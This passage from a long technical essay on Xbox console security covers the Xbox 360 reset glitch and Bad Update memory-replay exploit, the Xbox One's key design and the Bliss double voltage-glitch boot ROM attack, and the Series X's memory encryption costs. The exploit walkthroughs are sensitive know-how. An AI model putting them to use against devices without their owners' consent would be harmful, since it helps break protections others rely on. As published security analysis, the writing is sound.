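The slim model also brought back a weakness from the first Xbox. Microsoft had split the boot program in two and encrypted the second half with RC4, using a key derived from the console's own key. Anyone who knows part of an RC4 plaintext can work out the matching part of the key stream and use it to encrypt something else. The hackers guessed that the first few bytes were the same as on older consoles and replaced those bytes with a tiny program that printed the console's key.

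Memory encryption was irrelevant to this attack. On the slim model, the glitch happened before the processor had switched on its DRAM. On older consoles, the memory was already running and encrypted, but the hardware handled the attacker's program like any other. An integrity check on memory would not have stopped the attack either, because the attacker's code reached DRAM through the processor.

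GliGli called the attack on the slim model unpatchable, because the first half of the boot program did not check the fuses that Microsoft used to block old versions. Microsoft later brought the split boot program to older consoles through an update. According to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, this forced owners of those consoles to use the slower, less reliable method for years.

The attack got easier over time, as class breaks usually do. After detailed circuit diagrams appeared online, hackers found the slowdown signal they had been missing on the slim model, where it cut the processor's speed by a factor of 640. This left so much time for the pulse that the researcher at Positive Labs tried to do without the extra chip. The small controller in the southbridge had access to the reset line, and the console did not check a signature on its firmware. The resulting method became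 the most common way to modify the console.

### Bad Update: how the console encrypted the attacker's code

For 18 years after the 2007 fix, nobody published another way to take over the hypervisor through software alone. In February 2025, Miceli wrote in *I Code 4 Coffee* that the hypervisor had been nearly impenetrable for 20 years, and a week later published an exploit called Bad Update. Bad Update is the only one of the four attacks that defeated memory encryption itself.

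Miceli first read the hypervisor's machine code. The hypervisor offered 65 system calls at launch and 120 by the end of its life, and all of them checked their inputs carefully. Miceli also collected about 85 system updates and extracted about 25 small programs, signed by Microsoft, that the hypervisor would run on request. These had no simple bugs either, but one of them read data back from encrypted memory. An attacker who could put chosen data in that memory might be able to exploit the program.

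An attacker could change the ciphertext, because the encrypted path had no integrity check, but could not expect a blind change to produce even 16 useful bytes. According to the 2007 advisory, a key unique to each session would make it difficult to alter code in a way that others could repeat on their own consoles. Miceli got around this by having each console produce the necessary ciphertext itself.

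The system calls that Microsoft had provided for protecting game data made this possible. A program could reserve a page and write to it through the encrypted path, so that the processor encrypted the data. It could then read the same page through the unprotected path and save the ciphertext. The key and the address were automatically correct, so the only unknown was the whitening value, which had 1,024 possibilities.

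Miceli tested the idea on the library that plays the console's start-up animation, which a program could load and unload as often as it liked. The steps were as follows:

1. Save 16 bytes of the library's ordinary code from a particular page, to use as a marker.
2. Unload the library, then reserve and release the same physical page 1,024 times. This uses up the counter, and all later whitening values are random.
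3. About halfway through that count, have the console encrypt both the marker and the attacker's own code, and save the two ciphertexts. They share one whitening value, which the attacker does not need to know.
4. Load the library again and read the ciphertext of its first 16 bytes on that page. If it equals the saved marker, the page has the same whitening value as before. If it differs, unload the library and try again.
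5. After a match, copy the saved ciphertext of the attacker's code over the page. The processor decrypts it correctly and runs it.

The counter in step 2 kept saved ciphertext from becoming valid again as long as its values did not repeat. But it had only ten bits, so its values began repeating after 1,024 allocations, which a program could make quickly.

From then on, each load had a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. A match takes 1,024 tries on average. The chance of at least one match in n tries is

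1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ

which passes one half at n = 710. It reaches 63% after 1,024 tries and 95% after about 3,070. The average is higher than the even-money point because a few unlucky runs last very long. On Miceli's console, the test succeeded after 30 seconds to a minute.

A longer whitening value would have made this much harder. At the same speed, the typical wait would have risen to between 8 and 17 hours with 20 bits, and to between four and eight years with 32 bits. But a longer value would not have prevented replay within a single allocation.

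Another obstacle in step 5 was that the kernel could not write to pages of code. The hypervisor could, and it had one system call that stored a key of up to 2,048 bytes and another that copied the key to an address the caller supplied. The hypervisor wrote this copy through the unprotected path and rejected only addresses within its own memory. By storing ciphertext as the key and repeating the two calls, Miceli could overwrite any page of code outside the hypervisor with ciphertext.

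Microsoft needed an unprotected path to memory for the graphics chip and other devices, and a program could use that path to see and replace ciphertext. Software running on the console could therefore carry out a replay attack that normally requires hardware. On a machine without such a path, the attacker has to record and return the ciphertext with an interposer, as researchers did with server processors in 2025.

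### Why a buffer just over 64 KB had no integrity check

Controlling the kernel was not enough to run unsigned games, because the hypervisor checked signatures and its memory was in the protected path. Miceli returned to the signed program that read data back from encrypted memory. Microsoft used it during system updates to replace an early part of the boot software. The program decompressed a package of boot programs and kept its working data in a scratch buffer, including the address where the decompressed output should go.

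The protected path used 64 KB slots. The slot number was part of the upper half of an address, so even slots that were adjacent in memory did not have consecutive addresses. Code that ran past the end of one slot would not reach the next, so a program could use a larger buffer only if it handled the jump between slots explicitly.

The update program avoided this complication by putting regions smaller than 64 KB in protected memory and everything larger in encrypted memory. The decompressor processed data in 32 KB blocks, and its scratch buffer had to hold two of them plus a little bookkeeping data. The buffer therefore exceeded 64 KB only by the size of the bookkeeping data, so it went in encrypted memory. Miceli points out that with slightly smaller blocks, the buffer would have fit in protected memory and the attack would have had no target.

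The attack ran two threads. One ran the update program repeatedly, and each run gave the scratch buffer a random whitening value. The other watched the ciphertext at the start of the buffer for a saved marker. When the marker appeared, this second thread overwrote the output address with ciphertext for an address inside the hypervisor. The decompressor then wrote its next block to that address.

The integrity check did not stop this because the write came from a program with the hypervisor's privileges and went through the protected path, so the hardware encrypted the data and updated the checksum as it would for any legitimate write. Microsoft had protected the hypervisor's code but not the address that determined where a trusted program wrote.

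The main obstacle was the processor's cache. While the scratch buffer was in the cache, the decompressor used that copy, so changes in DRAM had no effect. Miceli first tried to alter another address in the buffer, but the program used it within 300 instructions of setting it, too soon for the cached copy to be evicted. The output address stayed in use for longer. The console also let games reserve part of the cache for exchanging data with the graphics chip. Reserving half of the cache for useless data raised the success rate from once every 10 to 15 minutes to once every 2 to 3 minutes.

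A successful write put 32 KB of Microsoft's boot code into the hypervisor, and Miceli could not choose the contents. But the last block, which was shorter than the others, contained two consecutive instructions that stored one byte at an address given by the caller and then returned. Miceli positioned the block so that these instructions replaced the beginning of a system call. Each use of that call then changed one byte anywhere in the console's memory. This was enough to redirect another system call to the attacker's code, which switched off the signature checks.

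Miceli could tell which block had been written without reading protected memory. The exploit monitored the ciphertext at two places in the hypervisor, one that the short block would overwrite and one beyond its end. If only the first changed, the short block had been written.

To start the exploit, Miceli used an overflow caused by an overlong name in a saved game for *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*. Domke had said in 2008 that such overflows did not help, and the console still would not run code from the saved game. But the stack was in plaintext memory, so Miceli could fill it with addresses of short pieces of existing, properly encrypted code and make the processor run those pieces in any order. The finished chain had just over 28,000 links.

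A complete run succeeds about 35% of the time and can take 20 minutes or more, and the owner has to repeat it each time they switch the console on. Miceli therefore recommends the reset glitch to people who want a modified console, although Bad Update doesn't require opening the case. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) reported the same month that a USB stick and the free trial of *Rock Band Blitz* could replace the Tony Hawk disc, and that the method worked on every version of the console with the latest system software.

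## The Xbox One: treating all data in memory as untrusted

Before Microsoft released its third console, the Xbox One, in November 2013, hackers had broken the Xbox 360's security with DMA writes, timing measurements and reset glitches. Tony Chen, who had worked on Xbox security since 2011 according to Microsoft's profile page *Tony Chen*, explained the new design in the 2019 talk that gave the ten-game threshold. The talk is the fullest public account of how a console maker decided which attacks were worth stopping.

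### The reasoning behind the ten-game threshold

Chen's goals were to prevent piracy and cheating. As 3mdeb reports it, the argument from there to the threshold of ten games per attack rests on five premises:

1. Microsoft earns its money on games, so widespread copying can threaten the whole business. Chen's example was Sega, which gave up making consoles in 2001.
2. A copied disc works if it is physically identical to the original, or if someone has altered the console so that it overlooks the difference. Physical attacks on the console matter in the latter case.
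3. The owner can make such alterations at home, with any tool and on any part outside the processor.
4. Altering the processor itself takes equipment that chip manufacturers use for analysis and debugging, and an owner who wants free games will not spend thousands of dollars on that.
5. An attack that costs more than about ten games, or $600, is not worth it to the owner.

These premises leave attacks on the silicon out of scope. In *SoK*, a survey of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) consider this boundary sensible. The features an attacker must alter are a hundred to a million times larger on a board than on a chip. A board also has at most thousands of components to understand, while a chip can have over a billion transistors.

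But they also describe an attack on the Xbox 360 that crossed the boundary cheaply. Microsoft had write-protected the memory in a disc drive's controller by grounding a wire inside the chip's package. Attackers cut the wire by drilling into the package at exactly the right spot, and companies sold kits that guided the drill for inexperienced owners. 3mdeb's notes describe a group that bought several consoles and scraped a chip away layer by layer to find out where to drill. (The notes seem to attach this story to the Xbox One, but Harrison and colleagues cite the same talk and place the drilling on the older drive.)

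The weak point is the assumption that chip-level work is too expensive, because in a class break many owners share its cost. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, v the cost of repeating it on one more console, and n the number of consoles that people use it on. The cost per console is

F/n + v

Suppose an attack costs $500,000 to develop and $40 to install on each console (both figures are invented). With ten users, the total cost per console is $50,040. With 1,000 users it is $540, which is under Microsoft's threshold, and with 100,000 it is $45. A high development cost therefore delays a class break, but the cost per console still falls as more people use the attack.

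The threshold also suits piracy better than cheating, since it isn't obvious how many games a cheat is worth, and one cheater spoils matches for many paying players. Microsoft's servers provided a second defence against cheating. A participant in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a forum thread posted by crtasm, explains that the console proves to the online service Xbox Live that it is genuine and in a secure state. This proof is a signed statement, called an attestation. If it fails, the console can't join online games.

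### A single chip, with a processor for secrets

On the Xbox 360, graphics data stayed unencrypted because the graphics chip was separate from the processor that held the keys. For the Xbox One, Microsoft and AMD put eight processor cores, the graphics processor and 15 smaller special-purpose processors on one piece of silicon, a system on a chip (SoC). The SoC measures 363 square millimetres and has 5 billion transistors, according to Herrera's *Microsoft talks Xbox One and Kinect at Hot Chips*. All these processors share one pool of memory, so an encryption unit at the edge of the chip can serve the graphics processor too.

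The SoC also kept much of the heaviest traffic on the chip, where data never crossed an outside wire. It contained 32 MB of fast memory with a peak rate of 204 GB per second, while the external DRAM supplied between 30 and 68 GB per second. An encryption unit therefore had to handle at most 68 GB per second, a quarter of the combined peak. The Xbox Series X later had to encrypt several times as much.

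The same chip holds a small ARM core, the security processor, which starts before the main cores. On the Xbox 360, the main processor could read important keys, so anyone who took it over learned them. On the Xbox One, according to Harrison and colleagues, the security processor carries out the operations that need secrets, and no other part of the chip can read those secrets. The security processor has its own connection to the memory encryption unit, so keys do not travel over wires shared with other circuits.

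This rule may not cover every key. To open an encrypted disk image, the main operating system apparently sends the image's header to the security processor, gets back the key for that one image, and decrypts the contents itself. Emily, Torus and tuxuser infer this in *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page on a researchers' wiki. If they are right, an attacker who controlled the operating system could steal the keys to individual games, but not the keys that protect those keys.

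Chen's team also limited when keys were available. 3mdeb notes that each startup stage could use only the keys it needed, which then became inaccessible, and that only the boot ROM could use the global key for the program that ran next. The security processor recorded a hash of each stage in special registers and used fuses to reject old versions.

3mdeb compares this scheme to DICE, a standard for deriving device secrets in steps. In simplified form,

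Kₙ₊₁ = H(Kₙ, H(Sₙ₊₁))

where Kₙ is the secret that stage n holds, Sₙ₊₁ is the next program, and H is a one-way hash. Stage n computes the next secret, hands it over and erases its own. If an attacker alters the next program, the hash changes and the program receives a useless secret. An attacker who takes over a later stage can't work backwards to an earlier secret.

RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, calls the console's arrangement of keys a "morphing key tree". Breaking one version of the system software did not let an attacker decrypt the next version, and Microsoft could replace any compromised program through an update, except the boot ROM, which nobody can update.

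After startup, a hypervisor based on Microsoft's Hyper-V runs three kinds of virtual machine, each with its own operating system. According to XboxOneResearch's *FAQ*, HostOS, which has a footprint of only about 90 MB, operates the hardware and manages the other machines. SystemOS runs the menus and apps, and games run in their own virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a bug in a game therefore controls only the game's machine and still has to break through the hypervisor or HostOS.

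### What the console encrypted and what it checked

| Data | Encrypted | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Startup programs in flash | Yes | Yes, with signatures and a hash of each stage |
| Operating system images | Yes | Yes, at startup |
| Games on disc or hard drive | Yes | The hypervisor checks code before it can run |
| DRAM | Yes, apparently with a separate key for each virtual machine | Not publicly specified |

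The operating system was easy to check because it did not change between updates. Microsoft delivered it in virtual disk files called XVDs, which the console treated as read-only and replaced whole, so a signed hash could cover each file. The only out-of-date data an attacker could put back was an older version of the file, so counting versions with fuses was enough to ensure freshness. The weights of a finished AI model also stay fixed between updates. The writable partitions started out empty, and a cold start returned the console to a state that Microsoft trusted.

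According to 3mdeb, the processor decrypted a game and then re-encrypted it under a different key before storing it in DRAM. Someone who recorded the memory traffic would therefore get ciphertext different from that on the disc.

Chen's abstract and 3mdeb's notes don't specify the cipher or how often keys were changed, and it is unclear whether the hardware could detect altered or replayed memory. The claim that virtual machines had separate keys comes from Harrison and colleagues, who rely partly on AMD's description of a later server feature that grew out of AMD's console work, so the console may have differed in detail.

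If their description is right, data written by one virtual machine decrypts to garbage when another reads it. Harrison and colleagues argue that this would have prevented the *King Kong* attack, in which the Xbox 360's hypervisor read a false table from unencrypted memory. That is true only if an attacker can't direct the hypervisor to memory it shares with a game. Some such memory must exist, since XboxOneResearch reports that the virtual machines appear to exchange data with HostOS through shared buffers.

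An integrity and freshness check over all of DRAM seems unlikely because of the space it would take. In Intel's SGX, tags and counts take up about a quarter of the protected region. At that rate, games would have lost about 2 GB of the console's 8 GB. A check on a small region is more plausible. The Xbox 360 had one for its hypervisor, and Harrison and colleagues say that limited on-chip space for hashes kept Microsoft from extending it. Software can also treat DRAM as untrusted without any hardware check if it never bases a security decision on what it reads back. The Xbox 360's hypervisor did this almost everywhere, and Bad Update exploited a program that did not.

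### The record before 2026

Chen wrote in 2019 that nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating in nearly six years. Harrison and colleagues still knew of no modchip for it in 2024, four years after Microsoft stopped making the console.

Hackers did find software flaws in that time, including one in Edge, the console's web browser. But XboxOneResearch explains that Edge ran in a sandbox and worked only while the console was connected to Xbox Live, which required the latest update. Owners therefore could not keep a console on an old, vulnerable version and exploit it offline, as some had done with the Xbox 360.

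An exploit called Collateral Damage, released in 2024, went further and took over the kernel of SystemOS. One of its developers, landr0id, writes in the forum thread that they would not call it a proper hack of the console because it did not compromise HostOS. To their surprise, however, the decrypted games that Microsoft wanted to protect were accessible from SystemOS, and other researchers managed to extract them. Memory encryption did not prevent this, presumably because the hardware decrypted the games for SystemOS as it normally would.

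### Bliss: two glitches in one startup

At the RE//verse conference in March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, the first public attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM. He had earlier read the original Xbox's boot ROM through its debugging port.

The boot ROM has only about 19 KB of code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. A participant in the forum thread says that someone had to recover this code by looking at the chip under a scanning electron microscope, and that it had no bugs. Attackers could still get in by making correct code run incorrectly.

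Microsoft had expected glitching after its experience with the Xbox 360. The boot ROM paused for random periods, so an attacker could not predict when a given instruction would run. Microsoft had also switched off the status codes that hackers had used for timing on the older console. The boot ROM kept a running hash of the steps it had completed, to catch any it had skipped. It ran parts of the startup code with restricted privileges, and a circuit called the memory protection unit confined each part to its own area of memory.

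Gaasedelen found reference points for his timing in faint changes in power consumption and in the electrical signals from the chip's reading of its fuses. He then used a circuit that briefly shorted one of the chip's power supplies to ground. Taking over the copying of data from flash would have left him confined to one area of memory, so he needed two glitches in the same startup:

1. He timed the earlier glitch to hit the loop that sets up the memory protection unit. The processor skipped the rest of the loop and never switched the unit on, so any code could now read, write and execute anywhere in the security processor's memory.
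2. The later glitch hit the routine that copies the header of the next program from flash. This routine saves the processor's registers, uses them to carry the data, and then restores them. The glitch disrupted the restoring, and data from the header ended up in the register that determines where execution continues. The processor jumped into the header, where Gaasedelen had put his own code.

The boot ROM had not yet checked a signature on any of this data. The code then altered another set of saved registers and gained full control of the security processor.

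Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one startup in 10,000. Finding the right timings took millions of restarts. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* reports that the finished attack succeeds within one to 30 minutes. That time is consistent with the one-in-10,000 rate only if the equipment makes around ten attempts per second or succeeds more often once it is tuned.

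The attack gives control of everything that starts after it. The owner can load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and can decrypt games and firmware, according to a news account quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026). According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen read all the fuses and had the console's encryption hardware decrypt each startup program. He proposes using the attack for repairs, such as replacing a failed flash chip or a disc drive that is cryptographically paired with the console.

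If the hardware decrypts on command but never reveals the key, an attacker can use the key without learning it, and every owner who wants to run unsigned code still has to attack their own console. Extracting a game requires only one compromised console, because the decrypted game is the same for everyone. Likewise, a thief who wanted an AI model's weights would need to break only one machine.

Memory encryption did not protect against Bliss, because the glitches hit while the security processor was running from ROM and memory on its own silicon, before the main cores had started. Afterwards, the attacker controlled the processor that supplies the memory encryption unit's keys. As with the reset glitch on the Xbox 360, neither encryption nor an integrity check on DRAM could keep out software that the processor had loaded.

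No one has publicly demonstrated an interposer attack on an Xbox One's memory, so it is unclear how well the encryption would have resisted a direct attack. The encryption may have discouraged people from trying, but the boot ROM was a better target anyway for someone who wanted lasting control of the console.

### Bliss measured against Chen's test

Glitching falls within the scope that Chen's team set. Harrison and colleagues classify it as a board-level attack because the attacker leaves the chip intact and manipulates only the signals and power that reach it. According to The CyberSec Guru, an owner repeating the attack would need a cheap microcontroller, a simple transistor circuit, and three or four soldered wires, and would have to remove a few capacitors. All of this would cost far less than $600.

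Gaasedelen began development in early 2024 and spent about two years on it, on top of the microscope work. As with the drill kits, only one person had to do the chip-level work that Chen had considered too expensive for an owner.

The 2013 console eventually failed the test, if one applies it literally. But the test as 3mdeb reports it has no time limit, and the date mattered more to Microsoft than the price. Bliss appeared more than five years after production ended, when few people were still buying games for the console. One participant in the forum thread argues that the security work was already worthwhile if it lasted a year.

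Bliss also does not work on later models. According to The CyberSec Guru, by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled circuits that detect sudden voltage drops. The Xbox One S, One X and Series consoles also have these monitors, along with a second core that takes on part of the security work. Gaasedelen thinks an attacker might be able to glitch the logic that evaluates the monitors' output, but he has no plans to try.

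### Did the console survive because few people attacked it?

The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) offers another explanation for the long record: breaking the console wasn't worth the effort. Nearly all of its games also ran on PCs, where pirates could get them more easily.

Microsoft had also given hobbyists less reason to break the console's security. On the first Xbox, the same system had locked out both Linux users and pirates, so the Linux users' discoveries helped the pirates. From 2016, Xbox One owners could switch an ordinary console into developer mode and install emulators or their own programs. According to XboxOneResearch, this mode loads a separate set of keys and leaves the retail keys inaccessible, so it does not help anyone copy a game.

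How long a console goes unbroken can't by itself separate difficulty from lack of interest. Suppose that attackers put in E years of skilled work and that each year has the same small chance r of producing a break. The probability that the console survives is then roughly

e^(−rE)

A long record shows that r times E was probably small, perhaps because the console was hard to break or because hardly anyone tried.

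The best evidence that the Xbox One was hard to break comes from its early years. Developer mode did not exist until more than two years after launch, and some of the console's own titles, such as *Halo 5*, never came to PCs in full, so owners then had much the same reasons to attack it as they had with earlier consoles. Huang obtained the first Xbox's key within three months, and the Xbox 360's hypervisor was broken a little over a year after launch. Nobody published anything comparable for the Xbox One in its early years. The outcome of Collateral Damage also suggests that the console was hard to break, because its developers tried to get into HostOS and failed.

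Bliss is evidence for the other side, because Gaasedelen had never glitched hardware before, according to The CyberSec Guru, and still succeeded in about two years. An experienced team at a modchip company could perhaps have done it during the console's commercial life, if the company had expected enough customers. But Gaasedelen made extensive use of AI help that was not available in 2014 to write emulators of the boot ROM and the hardware around it.

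Gaasedelen's motives also show the limits of the incentive argument. He no longer plays video games and says he has no interest in piracy, so the size of the game library didn't matter to him. The abstract of his talk suggests that he took the word "unhackable" as a challenge.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Microsoft's design took years of expert work to break, and because the market for pirated games was weak, no one did that work sooner. A company protecting something more valuable than games can copy the design, but it should expect more motivated attackers.

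## The Xbox Series X: encryption at the full speed of graphics memory

Microsoft said little in public about how the Xbox One encrypted its DRAM, and slightly more about the next console, the Xbox Series X, which came out in November 2020. *The Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Grossman and Andrews, 2021) describes a console built, like its predecessor, around an SoC that Microsoft developed with AMD. The same two architects had presented the chip in August 2020 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. Their slides, *Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Andrews and Grossman, 2020), list "DRAM security: full BW crypto, integrity check regions" among the specifications.

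"BW" stands for bandwidth, so "full BW crypto" means the encryption hardware keeps up with the memory at its fastest rate, 560 GB per second. The Xbox One's external memory runs at less than an eighth of that rate.

The phrase does not literally mean that the console encrypts everything, but any other reading makes little sense. *Inside Xbox Series X*, a technical preview, quotes the system architect Andrew Goossen on how the 16 GB of memory divides into 10 GB that runs at 560 GB per second and 6 GB that runs at 336. The difference affects only the graphics processor. Microsoft would not have needed encryption hardware that runs at the full rate just to encrypt the main processor cores' data. The console must therefore also encrypt graphics data, which the Xbox 360 left in plaintext.

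"Integrity check regions" are the parts of memory where the hardware detects altered data. Elsewhere, altered ciphertext decrypts to garbage, which the processor then uses.

### Thirty-five billion blocks per second

The console has ten GDDR6 chips, each with two channels of 16 data lines. Every line carries 14 gigabits per second, so

16 × 14 ÷ 8 = 28 GB per second for each channel

20 × 28 = 560 GB per second for all of them

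AES works on 16-byte blocks, so 28 GB per second is 1.75 billion blocks per second for each channel, or 35 billion in total. This total covers both encryption and decryption, because a channel carries either reads or writes at any moment.

One circuit can process that many blocks if it is pipelined. AES with a 128-bit key processes each block in ten rounds. A pipelined engine has separate hardware for each round, so it can work on ten blocks at once and finish one every clock cycle. At 1.75 GHz, one such engine would keep up with one memory channel. That clock rate is plausible, since the graphics processor on the same chip runs at 1.825 GHz.

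The simplest layout would have 20 engines, one beside each channel. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because Microsoft has not published the layout, and 40 engines at half the clock rate would give the same throughput.

An engine for each channel would also suit the console's uneven memory, because a single channel runs at the same rate in both the faster and slower parts. Six of the ten chips hold 2 GB each and four hold 1 GB each. The fast 10 GB is spread across all ten chips, while the other 6 GB is only on the six larger ones, which together supply 6 × 56 = 336 GB per second.

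The figure of 1.75 billion is a minimum. In AES-XTS, a standard mode that varies the encryption by address, the hardware computes the secret value T with an extra AES operation. If it does this once for every 64 bytes, each group of four blocks takes five operations, and the load rises to about 2.2 billion per channel. The designer then needs a faster clock or more hardware.

None of this requires exotic technology. In *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption*, Synopsys, which sells chip designs, describes pipelined AES-XTS engines that scale to terabits per second. The console's full memory rate is about 4.5 terabits per second.

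Encryption at full bandwidth still adds some delay. Ten rounds at one clock tick each take 5.7 nanoseconds at 1.75 GHz, and a real engine may need more ticks. A graphics processor can often hide this delay by switching to other work, but a main processor core has less to switch to.

### Why an integrity check on everything costs more

Encryption needs more circuits as memory gets faster. An integrity check also needs space for its hashes or tags, and that space grows with the amount of memory being checked.

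*Flexible Memory Addressing For Data Security* (Sell, Chen and Paternoster, 2015), a Microsoft patent application from September 2013, describes one way to deal with this. Its memory controller gives software several views of the same physical memory, each with its own key. Tony Chen later explained the Xbox One's security, and Paul Paternoster went on to lead Microsoft's implementation of the Series X chip, according to his biography in *XBOX SERIES X SoC* (Paternoster, Maki and colleagues, 2021). These links make the application a good guide to Microsoft's thinking, but nothing in it shows that the Series X uses this design.

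In the application's example, the top three bits of an address select one of eight "key spaces". Six encrypt data without checking it, one encrypts and checks it, and the last is for communicating with devices and does not store data in main memory. The idea of using address bits this way goes back to the Xbox 360, and Morais and Andrews (2008) had patented an earlier version in *System and method for using address bits to signal security attributes*.

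The checked space covers 64 MB of the 16 GB of memory. For each 64-byte block, the controller keeps a 2-byte hash in a table on the processor chip. With about a million blocks, the table takes 2 MB. A second, tiny table lets software place the checked pages anywhere in memory instead of reserving one continuous stretch. Sell and colleagues suggest using this space for copy-protection data or operating system data.

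The same method would not work for all 16 GB:

| What the hardware checks | Space for hashes or tags | Where they could go |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB, with 2 bytes per 64-byte block | 2 MB | On the chip |
| 16 GB, with 2 bytes per 64-byte block | 512 MB | DRAM |
| 16 GB, with tags and write counts as in Intel's SGX | About 4 GB | DRAM |

The Series X chip has 76 MB of on-chip memory, including all its caches, according to *Inside Xbox Series X*. Even if Microsoft had used all of it for 2-byte hashes, they would have covered only about 2.4 GB of memory.

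Keeping the table on the chip also lets the controller detect replay without the tree of counters that SGX needs, because the table always holds the hash of the latest value. But the hash is only 2 bytes, so a random change has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. If each failure forced a 30-second restart, an attacker would need about 23 days on average to get one change accepted, and the accepted data would still usually be garbage.

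Moving the hashes into DRAM removes the limit on space but uses memory bandwidth. With tags the size of SGX's, one 64-byte fetch brings in the tags for eight blocks. If a game reads memory in order, the tags take up a ninth of the traffic, about 62 GB per second, which is nearly as much as the Xbox One's external memory could supply. If the game reads scattered addresses, each block may need its own tag fetch, which can halve the useful bandwidth. Write counts for freshness would use still more.

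Memory capacity was also scarce. Andrews and Grossman report that DRAM prices had been falling by only about 5% a year, compared with a traditional 30%, and that Microsoft chose fast flash storage partly so the console would need less DRAM. Games get 13.5 GB of the 16 GB. Giving up 4 GB for tags and counts would have undone much of the effort to save memory.

Microsoft also uses the Series X chip in its cloud gaming servers, and AMD added error correction for the memory there. Error correction cannot replace an integrity check, however. An error-correcting code catches accidental faults, but it contains no secret, so an attacker who can choose what the memory returns can supply a matching code.

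### What separate keys leave open

Sell and colleagues use the separate key spaces to contain a hijacked process. If it reads another process's page, it gets only nonsense.

If the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can make use of data decrypted with the wrong key, even though it is meaningless. Suppose an attacker who controls the graphics process gains access to a page belonging to the main processor. The page holds ciphertext C, which the wrong key decrypts to a meaningless value X. The attacker saves X and waits until the page has changed. Writing X back through the same key space encrypts it to C again, which restores the old data without the attacker ever seeing the ciphertext or the plaintext. Miceli's Bad Update exploit did something similar through the Xbox 360's unprotected path.

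The page tables and the hypervisor should prevent such access. If they fail, the checked key space still detects the change, because its table holds the hash of the newer data. This is a good reason to put the hypervisor's own data in that key space, along with any addresses the hypervisor acts on, such as the one Miceli altered.

Microsoft has not disclosed which data the Series X checks. If a game stored its count of remaining trial minutes outside the checked regions, an owner able to replay memory traffic could restore an earlier, higher count, as in the earlier example. The same attack on a texture would only produce a wrong picture.

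### What Microsoft paid for it

Microsoft gave no price for the chip, but Andrews and Grossman used dollar signs to rank four generations by cost: "$" for the 2013 Xbox One chip, "$-" for the One S, "$+" for the One X and "$++" for the Series X. The Series X chip measures 360.4 square millimetres, slightly less than the first Xbox One chip, so its size does not explain the increase. The architects attributed it to a higher price per silicon wafer and a lower yield, the share of chips that work. Cutress (2020) reported in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* that the presenters called the chip significantly more expensive.

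They responded by adding specialised circuits, which do a job in less space and with less power than general-purpose ones. They describe the area taken up by several graphics features as tiny or minor but give no figure for memory encryption. Hot Gamez News' *Xbox Series X silicon* (2020) puts the ten memory controllers at roughly 11% of the chip, or about 40 square millimetres. The encryption engines may be inside the controllers and take up part of that area, or they may be elsewhere on the chip.

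It is also unclear how much power the encryption uses. Paternoster and colleagues identify the main processor cores as the part that limited the console's cooling, so the encryption did not create the worst hot spot.

The console went on sale in the United States for $499. Microsoft sold its consoles at a loss, so the hardware's cost can't be inferred from the price. The price does show that Microsoft, which was watching chip area closely, could afford to include encryption at 560 GB per second in a mass-market product.

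Microsoft made this choice even though the memory wires were already difficult to tap. Each carries data 35 times as fast as the wires Huang tapped on the first Xbox. According to Goossen, keeping signals clean at this speed was hard enough that Microsoft settled for 320 data wires instead of the 384 on the One X. A probe soldered to the board would disturb those signals.

The slides do not explain why Microsoft encrypted the memory anyway. The most likely reason is that Microsoft kept the Xbox One's rule that the processor cannot trust DRAM, which Chen had set out a year earlier. A console also stays on sale for years while the tools for attacking it get cheaper, and Microsoft cannot add encryption hardware to machines it has already sold.

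### The keys and the storage engines

A separate security processor, which Microsoft calls the HSP or Pluton, is the chip's root of trust, the component that all other security depends on. It includes a feature called SHACK (Secure Hardware Crypto Keys). The processor probably supplies the memory keys directly, as on the Xbox One, but the slides do not include this detail.

Another unit, the MSP, decrypts and decompresses games as they come off the solid-state drive. Its four encryption engines together handle just over 5 GB per second, less than a hundredth of the memory rate, so their performance isn't evidence of how fast DRAM can be encrypted. The MSP also has four hash engines with about the same combined speed. Microsoft could provide as much hashing as encryption for storage, where data arrives slowly and game files seldom change.

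### What is still unknown, and who has attacked it

The Hot Chips slides do not specify the cipher, mode, or number of keys used to protect DRAM. They also omit the size of the checked regions, the type of hash, and whether the hardware detects replay. Paternoster and colleagues mention AES only on a slide about the security processor and the MSP. None of the audience questions that Cutress recorded at Hot Chips were about memory encryption.

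The slides also don't give a measured overhead. The 560 GB per second figure is the number of wires multiplied by their speed, so it would be the same without encryption. Measuring the overhead would require running the same games with encryption switched off, and no such comparison appears to be public.

Outside researchers have not filled these gaps, because the known attacks did not target the memory. Collateral Damage, the 2024 exploit that reached only SystemOS, also worked on the Series X, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft then patched the flaw and blacklisted the app that attackers used to get in, as Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports. Bliss does not affect the Series consoles, according to KitGuru.

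Nobody appears to have published a hardware break of the Series X by late 2026. In October, *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) described a surge in console modding with AI tools, but the current console it names as a target is the PlayStation 5. As with the Xbox One, the lack of a published break is weak evidence that the memory encryption is strong, because hobbyists can already use developer mode. Barr also reports that Microsoft has set up Xbox Labs, a division that openly embraces modding.

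## PlayStation 3, 4 and 5: consoles for comparison

Memory encryption was one of many things that improved between the first Xbox and the Series X, so we can't tell from Microsoft's consoles alone how much of the improvement came from encryption. Sony's PlayStation 3 (2006), PlayStation 4 (2013) and PlayStation 5 (2020) competed for the same buyers and attracted some of the same hackers, so they allow a rough comparison. However, public sources establish how Sony handled memory encryption on only one of the three.

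### PlayStation 3: a write that never reached memory

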